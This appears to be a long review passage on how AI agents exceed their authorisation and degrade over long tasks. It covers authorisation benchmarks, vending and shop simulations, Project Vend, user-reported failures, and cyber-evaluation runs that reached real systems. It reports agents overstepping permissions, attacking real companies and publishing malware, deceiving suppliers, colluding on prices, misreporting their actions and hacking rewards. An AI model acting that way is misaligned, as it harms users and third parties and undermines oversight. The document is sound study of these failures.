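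The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, a small part of a modern context window. Chen's agents never broke a visible rule in histories of similar length. One difference is that Chen's rules forbade the action the user later requested, whereas Shen and colleagues' rules required an extra step before an action the user wanted. An agent may find it easier to recognise a forbidden request than to remember a required step. But this is only a guess, and a study by Gamage that Chen cites found that compliance with prohibitions declined in long conversations while compliance with positive instructions held steady.

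Shen and colleagues' remedy stores each limit when the user states it and repeats the relevant ones when a task resumes. Before any action runs, it also applies the deterministic check described earlier. Together, these steps reduced GPT-5.5's unsafe completions to zero and raised its safe completions from 76.3% to 94.0%. For Qwen3.5-4B, just repeating the limits cut unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%. The tasks suited this method well because every limit had the form "do A before B", which is easy to turn into a program.

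### Measuring what an agent had permission to do

Users leave most limits on an agent unstated. Someone who asks an agent to diagnose a software error and consult an online forum doesn't usually add that the agent must not post there in their name. In October, Zhang, Li and colleagues built a benchmark for unstated limits like this one (*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, 2026).

They define permission for each task with a three-part authorisation contract: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside the authorisation. In the forum example, the list includes posting a reply. The agent receives only the instruction. The simulated computer doesn't block the listed actions, because being able to do something isn't the same as having permission to do it. Every task can be completed without them. A judge model reads the record of each run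 and decides separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it took a listed action.

The 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which real agents exceeded their authorisation. Each task adds a source of pressure, such as a tempting shortcut or a colleague who calls the extra step reasonable. Four models were tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, giving 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 1,315 of these runs (19.2%). The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst.

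| Model | Completed the task | Asked the user before finishing | Exceeded authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 43.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 45.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 30.0% | 23.7% |

Agents overstepped their authorisation about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as in runs where they did not (19.7%). Increasing reasoning effort barely changed the average rate, from 19.3% to 19.1%, but it lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2% to 19.6%.

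In matched tasks, agents overstepped their limits more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when a malicious text told them to overstep or forged a permission (17.6%). Developers have trained models to resist malicious instructions, but an extra step that looks helpful doesn't resemble an attack. Whether the extra action would do direct harm made no clear difference to how often agents overstepped, so a benchmark that counts only harmful outcomes would miss more than a third of the cases.

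Zhang and colleagues built every task around a situation in which an agent had already gone wrong or plausibly might, so they overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. But the figure may also be too low, since an agent could overstep in ways that aren't on the benchmark's list. Runs ended after 35 turns, so the benchmark doesn't cover long assignments.

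The oversteps seem to cluster in particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets. If every run had independently carried the same 19.2% risk, the figure would have been 47%. Running an agent several times and taking the majority result would therefore not remove the failures.

### Who decides what a vague instruction permits

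In the benchmark, the contract specifies what the user authorised. Real users don't write contracts, and people can disagree about what an instruction covers. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send the dates of their shows to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. A human checker thought this exceeded the instruction, while the judge model treated the extra details as useful context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs that the human checked, but both were working from an existing list of what the instruction covered. They would probably agree less often if each had to draw up that list from the instruction.

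Some vague instructions may have no correct interpretation until the user clarifies them. Someone who writes "clean up my inbox" may never have considered whether that includes old messages from a former employer. Whether the agent deletes or keeps those messages, it is guessing, but a wrong guess is easy to correct only if it kept them. It therefore seems best for agents to interpret vague permissions narrowly when an action is hard to undo, and more broadly otherwise.

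Users can prevent many of these guesses by writing the permission down. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent could touch. The agent went beyond its scope in 17.1% of the scenarios without the statement and in none with it, which agrees with Pochampally's results for written policies. A benchmark that spells out the permissions in every prompt therefore tests whether agents can follow a list, and gives little evidence of how they behave without one.

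A harness's default settings can also affect whether an agent oversteps. Across Qu and colleagues' roughly 7,500 runs, three products with permissive settings overstepped at rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, depending on the model. The rate was between 0.2% and 4.5% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, OpenHands did hardly better than the other two harnesses, at 18.1% against 19.6% and 19.7%, probably because their sandbox left the forbidden actions open in all three, so the model decided whether to ask. Qu and colleagues also score oversteps separately from task completion, so an agent that stopped to ask and then did nothing would get a perfect score on oversteps.

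### The cost of asking

Agents in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark could ask a simulated user questions at any time. They overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked before finishing and in 21.6% of the others. The rate was lower in the runs with questions for every model and harness. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more in tasks where the boundary is easy to notice. Claude Sonnet 5 asked more than five times as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash but overstepped only slightly less often.

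The timing of a question also matters. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked and overstepped, its first question came after its first overstep. In the other 99, the agent asked before overstepping, but perhaps about something else.

Real people are busier than the simulated user, which replied at once, never got tired and always refused the listed actions. In the 2026 study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven go beyond what the day's goals require, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. If the agent asked before every action, 11 of its 18 questions would be about things the person had already requested. Someone who has approved ten obvious requests may approve the eleventh without reading it, and the questions then provide no protection.

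An agent should ask first if the expected loss from acting without permission is greater than the loss from interrupting the user. Suppose a question takes a minute of the user's time, and there is a 5% chance that the user wants to keep a certain file. If the agent moves the file to the trash and restoring it takes five minutes, the expected loss is 15 seconds, so the agent should go ahead. If permanent deletion would destroy a day's work (480 minutes), the expected loss is 24 minutes, so the agent should ask.

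This is difficult because the agent has to estimate these quantities itself. Pochampally cites the AgentBoundary benchmark, in which models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that merely looked risky. An agent like this asks about the wrong things, and asking more often would not help it much. Users can avoid some questions by turning an answer into a standing permission, such as "you may always delete build files". But that permission is only text in the context, and if a summary keeps "may always delete" and drops "build files", the agent will be working from a broader permission than the user gave.

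## Year-long simulated businesses and real shops

If a summary leaves out an instruction, the omission may not matter until months later, and most of the experiments described so far ended much sooner. To watch agents for longer, researchers have given them small businesses to run, first in simulations and then in real offices.

### Long runs made of easy steps

When an agent fails at a hard task lasting several days, it may have lost track of the work or met a problem it couldn't solve. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) separates these explanations by making every step easy. The agent runs a vending machine by ordering drinks, stocking them, setting prices and paying a small fee. A model that can write an email can do each of these once, so if the business still fails, the agent probably lacks long-term coherence, which is the ability to keep acting sensibly towards the same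 goal.

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of the testing company Andon Labs, published Vending-Bench in February 2025, and its results are now out of date. The agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It could search the web, send emails, check its balance and storeroom, and instruct a second agent that filled the vending machine and collected the cash. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from price, season, weather and day of the week. The agent's context held only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes of any length. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

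Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person, who spent five hours on the same task, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went wrong. Some of this variation comes from the simulation, since model-written supplier replies differ from run to run, as *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out. The person did only one run, so nobody knows how much human results would vary.

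### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run went wrong when the agent assumed that its goods had arrived before they had. Suppliers confirmed each order with an expected arrival date, and a separate email announced the delivery. The agent told the second agent to stock the machine too early, and the second agent reported an error. The first agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery email.

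Instead, the agent treated the error as a system failure. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that the business was closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, and the agent reported these charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. It had lost $24 and still had $476, by its own count. When an automatic message told it to continue, it replied that the business was dead, and it sold nothing for the rest of the run.

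The error and the charges were both real, but the agent interpreted each in light of its earlier mistake and reached a worse conclusion. Feedback made the mistake grow, as in the room with the heater wired backwards.

Other models failed after similar mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom only once, before the goods came, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay it $30,926.50. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent wrote about its tools instead of calling them. In a rare recovery, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business a failure, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

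### Whether a full memory caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when their 30,000-token memory filled up. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after that point, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. They conclude that growing input length alone cannot explain the breakdowns.

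The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it is 0.81 for the other eight models. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests its figures come from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove that a full memory causes failure, because a model that moves quickly through the simulated days would reach both dates late.

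In a separate, more convincing experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. If losing old messages were the agents' main problem, a larger memory should have helped. All the models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than the benchmark gave them.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the additions include adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the harness trims the context when it reaches 69,000 tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

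Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, though this is a calculation and not the result of anyone's run. The newest scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, and none reaches a quarter of that sum:

| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 24.6% |
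| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 14.7% |

For comparison, Futurism reported just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra's balance over five runs as $15,515 ± $1,074. The ± is unexplained, but whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error, the worst run must have ended above $11,000, since a lower result would have widened the spread. So none of these runs can have collapsed like Sonnet's. Five runs are too few to rule out occasional breakdowns, though, because a model that breaks down in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of getting through five without a breakdown.

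A final balance also does not show when the money came in. An agent that sells well until July and then neglects the machine can end the year with the same balance as one that sells modestly all year. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### Shops that agents neglect

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) measured activity as well as profit. Eight models each ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, using data on 98,843 real products from a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The shop held no stock, so each order triggered a purchase from a supplier. The shop paid the supplier at once but received its own money only after delivery, and refunds and bad reviews arrived later. Agents could act twice a day. Each model did three runs in ReAct, a plain harness, and three in Hermes, which adds planning, code execution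 and more memory tools. Three people who had never run an online shop did the same job.

The people finished with an average of 217,610 yuan. The best of the sixteen combinations of model and harness, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human average. Six of the combinations earned less than a fixed program, which made 24,480 yuan by removing unsold or disrupted products every day and refilling the shelf from a market report.

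The people won by handling more than nine times as many orders as GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct, although they kept 35% of sales as profit, compared with its 51%. They also never neglected the shop. Shi and colleagues measured how often each operator acted during its least active 30 days. The people acted at every decision point, while the agents acted at between 10.6% and 99.4% of them. Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct acted at 68% of decision points in its busiest quarter and at 23% after its decline. After a Kimi K2.6 agent concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, it did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points.

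False beliefs still did lasting damage. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. This didn't work because each product in the simulation had its own demand, but the agent cut the shop from 47 products to three. On day 282, a Qwen3.7-Max agent wrongly recalled that the year would end on day 285, and it stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left. Such an error can persist throughout one run and be absent from the next, so a comparison between runs would count it as variance rather than bias.

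Degradation still appeared in models from mid-2026, mostly as neglect rather than the wild emails of 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was the exception. It stayed active all year, but still earned less than a fifth of what the people earned.

Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The people used a dashboard designed for them and spread the work over five days, while the agents worked from text and had their histories compressed. Three people are also a small sample. Among the agents, Qwen3.7-Max's results in Hermes varied too much across three runs to establish that it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 52,930 yuan there.

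### Coherence without good conduct

An agent is coherent if its actions keep serving its goal, and its conduct is good if they also respect the bounds people intended. The Sonnet agent that wrote to the FBI was incoherent, but an agent can also be coherent and behave badly, for example by methodically cheating its suppliers for a whole year. Money gained by lying raises the bank balance as much as money earned honestly, so Andon Labs also examines what the agents wrote and did.

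In the September tests, all three new models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and made this a written policy. The notes that keep an agent coherent can therefore also preserve its misconduct.

Andon Labs also runs an Arena, in which several agents compete at one location and can email each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five games, in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered passing it off as "market stabilization". In other simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

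Dishonesty didn't reliably raise profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and made less profit. But Fable 5 lied to a supplier, colluded and still earned less than Opus 4.7. In the Arena it finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to collude. Claude Opus 5 set a record in the test where a model runs a machine alone, while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that called for refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 came second in the July Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. A buyer can't infer from these models' profits how honestly they did business.

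Human buyers also claim to have better quotes when they haggle, though few would keep goods they hadn't paid for. It is unclear how much of the models' conduct would carry over to real business. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so it might treat real customers better.

### What real customers did

Anthropic's report *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes a shop whose customers could argue about the price, unlike the formula that simulated customers in the original Vending-Bench. For about a month, an agent nicknamed Claudius, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and secretly played the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to Claudius on Slack.

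Employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused requests for dangerous items, but was much easier to exploit as a shopkeeper. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others asked for them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When someone pointed out that 99% of its customers qualified for its 25% employee discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

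Claudius also made mistakes without any encouragement, and the shop lost money. It told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes recorded an imaginary meeting at which security had explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke, and it went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. A second false belief seems to have ended it, so an agent that resumes normal work may not have found out what went wrong.

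### Better tools, procedures and an AI manager

In December 2025, Anthropic published a second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory list showing what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering an item. Weeks with losses became rare, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

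Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but they were realistic. We can't tell from the trial how much each change contributed, because the model, tools and instructions all changed during the same period, and customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

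Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it denied, and refunds tripled while store credits doubled. If an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10, a 25% discount still leaves a profit of $1.50, whereas a full refund to a customer who keeps the item loses $6. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the manager.

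Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". A supervisor helps if it can notice or do things that the system it supervises can't, and Cash had few such abilities. Another new agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which let Claudius focus on food and drinks.

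Customers found new weaknesses. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to sign until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager's name, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and people had to step in. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists, who tested both versions of the set-up, got a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the entire inventory for free.

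These customers were more likely than most people to try to trick a vending machine, so the shop probably lost more to manipulation than an ordinary one would. But they also forgave mistakes that might have brought complaints or lawsuits elsewhere. The trial is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but not of how often typical shoppers would exploit them. Adding machines didn't remove this limitation at first, because all seven that Andon Labs had by August 2025 were in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

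In June 2026, Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and that humans probably couldn't do much better now. That would be a big improvement on the first phase, but it is the judgement of someone whose company builds the system. The machine may also have become boring partly because customers had lost interest in testing it.

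### Starting a business with real money

Unlike a shop in an office, a new business has to find its customers. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave agents running seven leading models $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and let them work for 72 hours. The agents earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time asleep, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

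The company voided the invoices immediately, but the recipients were real people, so agents' misconduct in business can't be explained only by their knowing that nobody can be hurt. The trial ran one agent per model, so it can't be used to rank the models. The agents were also given the goal of making as much money as possible, with few stated limits, which makes this kind of conduct more likely.

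Andon Labs set firmer rules in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results appeared on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The models could not contact strangers to sell to them and had to offer easy refunds. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 businesses lost money over that time. One that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

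GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, although it made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business. An agent that spent nothing would have ranked higher. Many sound businesses lose money in their first three days, so ranking agents by profit over that period mostly rewards spending little.

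## Records of everyday use and reports of incidents

The trials with real shops and start-ups involved a few dozen agents at most. Ordinary customers use agents on a far larger scale, and the company that supplies the model can measure how long agents run and how often people step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Claude Code, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't link these calls to the rest of the runs they came from.

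### How long people leave an agent alone

In Claude Code, a turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew the most. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

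The time agents ran rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR measured how long a person would need and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. A fast agent could do five hours of human work in 40 minutes. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unattended.

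Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching for trouble.

That may be right, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The data cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start. Users also don't always interrupt because they have caught a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow,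 stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval before an action in 11%. These counts don't show whether it asked at the right moments. In the authorisation benchmark described earlier, most agents that both asked and overstepped had asked too late.

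In the sample of tool calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figure is probably below 73%. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for complex tasks, compared with 87% for simple ones.

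A rate of 0.8% per action doesn't establish how many runs include an irreversible step. If every action independently carried that chance, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. If a few email agents took all the irreversible steps, most runs would include none. Anthropic can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because it sampled single actions rather than whole runs.

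These records cover one company's customers, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. People can test code before they use it, which makes coding easier to supervise than legal or medical work. The records show how much freedom people gave their agents, but not how often the agents abused it.

### Failures that users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for such abuses in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They focused on delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect. They did not count cases where the agent only failed because it could not solve the problem.

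A language model found 6,623 separate failures of this kind described in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories, including false reports, disobeyed instructions, wasted resources and leaked information. The table lists the four most common categories and four that concern permission.

| What the agent did | Number | Share of the 6,623 reported failures |
|---|---|---|
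| Ran on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course or plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Misreported its own actions | 679 | 10.3% |
| Went beyond the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

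The 7.5% means that agents exceeded their scope in 498 of the 6,623 failures people described. It is not the share of all runs in which this happens, or the share of users who have seen it. Nobody knows how many runs these people had started, or how many went well.

Failures to ask came up more than three times as often as needless questions, but this doesn't show that agents should ask more. People are more likely to write about losing their files than about having to approve an unnecessary request.

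Mittal and colleagues checked how well the posts reflect experience by surveying 73 frequent users of agents. Each read descriptions of five kinds of failure and said which they had experienced. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had practically no correlation with how many people had experienced it (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the reported failures, yet 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

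Five of 17 participants in the survey had known an agent to bypass a safety or security control. The survey can miss failures, though, because participants could only report what they noticed, and they rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. It also counts people who have ever seen a failure, so it doesn't give a failure rate per run.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The share of failures that involved broken instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but the share would also fall if people complained more about something else, and complaints about wasted time and resources did make up a growing share.

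### The deleted inbox

An incident report traces one failure back to its causes. In February 2026, an agent deleted emails from a user's inbox although the user had told it to wait. The instruction had apparently dropped out of the agent's context during compaction. This incident led Wang and colleagues to test the same situation in simulated inboxes.

The set-up was faulty because the harness could lose a rule when it summarised the history, and nothing outside the model blocked a deletion that the user had not approved. The model's own conduct is harder to judge. If the instruction was lost, the agent did not knowingly disobey, though it could still have asked before deleting anything. It may instead have ignored an instruction it could still see, or worked from a summary that misstated the task.

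Wang and colleagues' sessions make the loss of the instruction the likeliest explanation, but they can't settle what happened in the original inbox.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records.

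Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Each of the seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

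All the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. None of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack, and each exercise also had a feature that helped mislead the model.

| Model | What else went wrong in the set-up | How the model described the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
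| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise's documents referred to a real public software repository | Simulated | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | The assigned target shut down after 24 hours | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | The model stopped its attack |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

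Mythos 5's conduct worried Anthropic most. The model published malicious software in the public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but its later reasoning returned to the view that everything around it was simulated.

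In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The models had been misinformed, and they acted consistently with what they said they believed. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on those statements. It now also attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

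### Testing the explanations

An honest mistake and a convenient one can look the same in a transcript. To tell them apart, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the recorded runs with some of the text changed, and watched what the models did next.

Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model some reason to discount realistic details.

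Researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and gave it clearer evidence that the system was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead only because it was mistaken about the system, correcting the mistake should have changed its behaviour. An unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet did stop it from using that route, but in 22% of continuations it still looked for a simulated version of the same plan.

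A reminder about which systems were in scope worked well only when the model had just read it. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read. That fell to 55% with one turn in between and 40% with three. The reminder's effect also faded in the other two models that Anthropic studied closely. In a run as long as Mythos 5's, which had 1,881 actions, a rule given at the beginning would be followed by a great deal of other text that could weaken its effect.

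Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew it had reached a real company but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. Proof that the company was real hardly changed how often it acted against the company's system (69% of continuations before, 67% after). A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and an explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero. Its behaviour therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission, but it rarely checked whether it did.

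The internal research model stopped once it recognised a real company, which looked reassuring in July but may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

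The best evidence that the set-up mattered also comes from the same model. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end an impossible task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of its target shutting down. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up eight times, but the command did not work.

It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told its answer was private (27% against 13%), which suggests it held something back. Tools for reading a model's internal activity also gave weak evidence of this, but they sometimes produce false explanations, and Anthropic calls their results inconclusive.

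### Replications and causes in training

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations and tested several models in them. In one, the models could capture the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. In the other, they had ordinary coding tasks that they couldn't complete without crossing the boundary of their test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted to cross the boundary in the coding tasks |
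|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did clearly better than Mythos 5 on both tests. In the security exercise, however, they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier and the results don't show steady improvement. The coding tasks do show steady improvement, apart from Mythos 5, and they show that the problem also occurs outside hacking exercises.

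The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke misconduct. In every run with severe harm, the model's output also stated, correctly, that the systems or the people were fake, so its conclusion may have been reasonable. This is only slightly reassuring, because Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion when it was using the real internet.

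Anthropic found no single cause of these incidents in training. One possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without properly doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed this. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, while the same model before this training and Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents.

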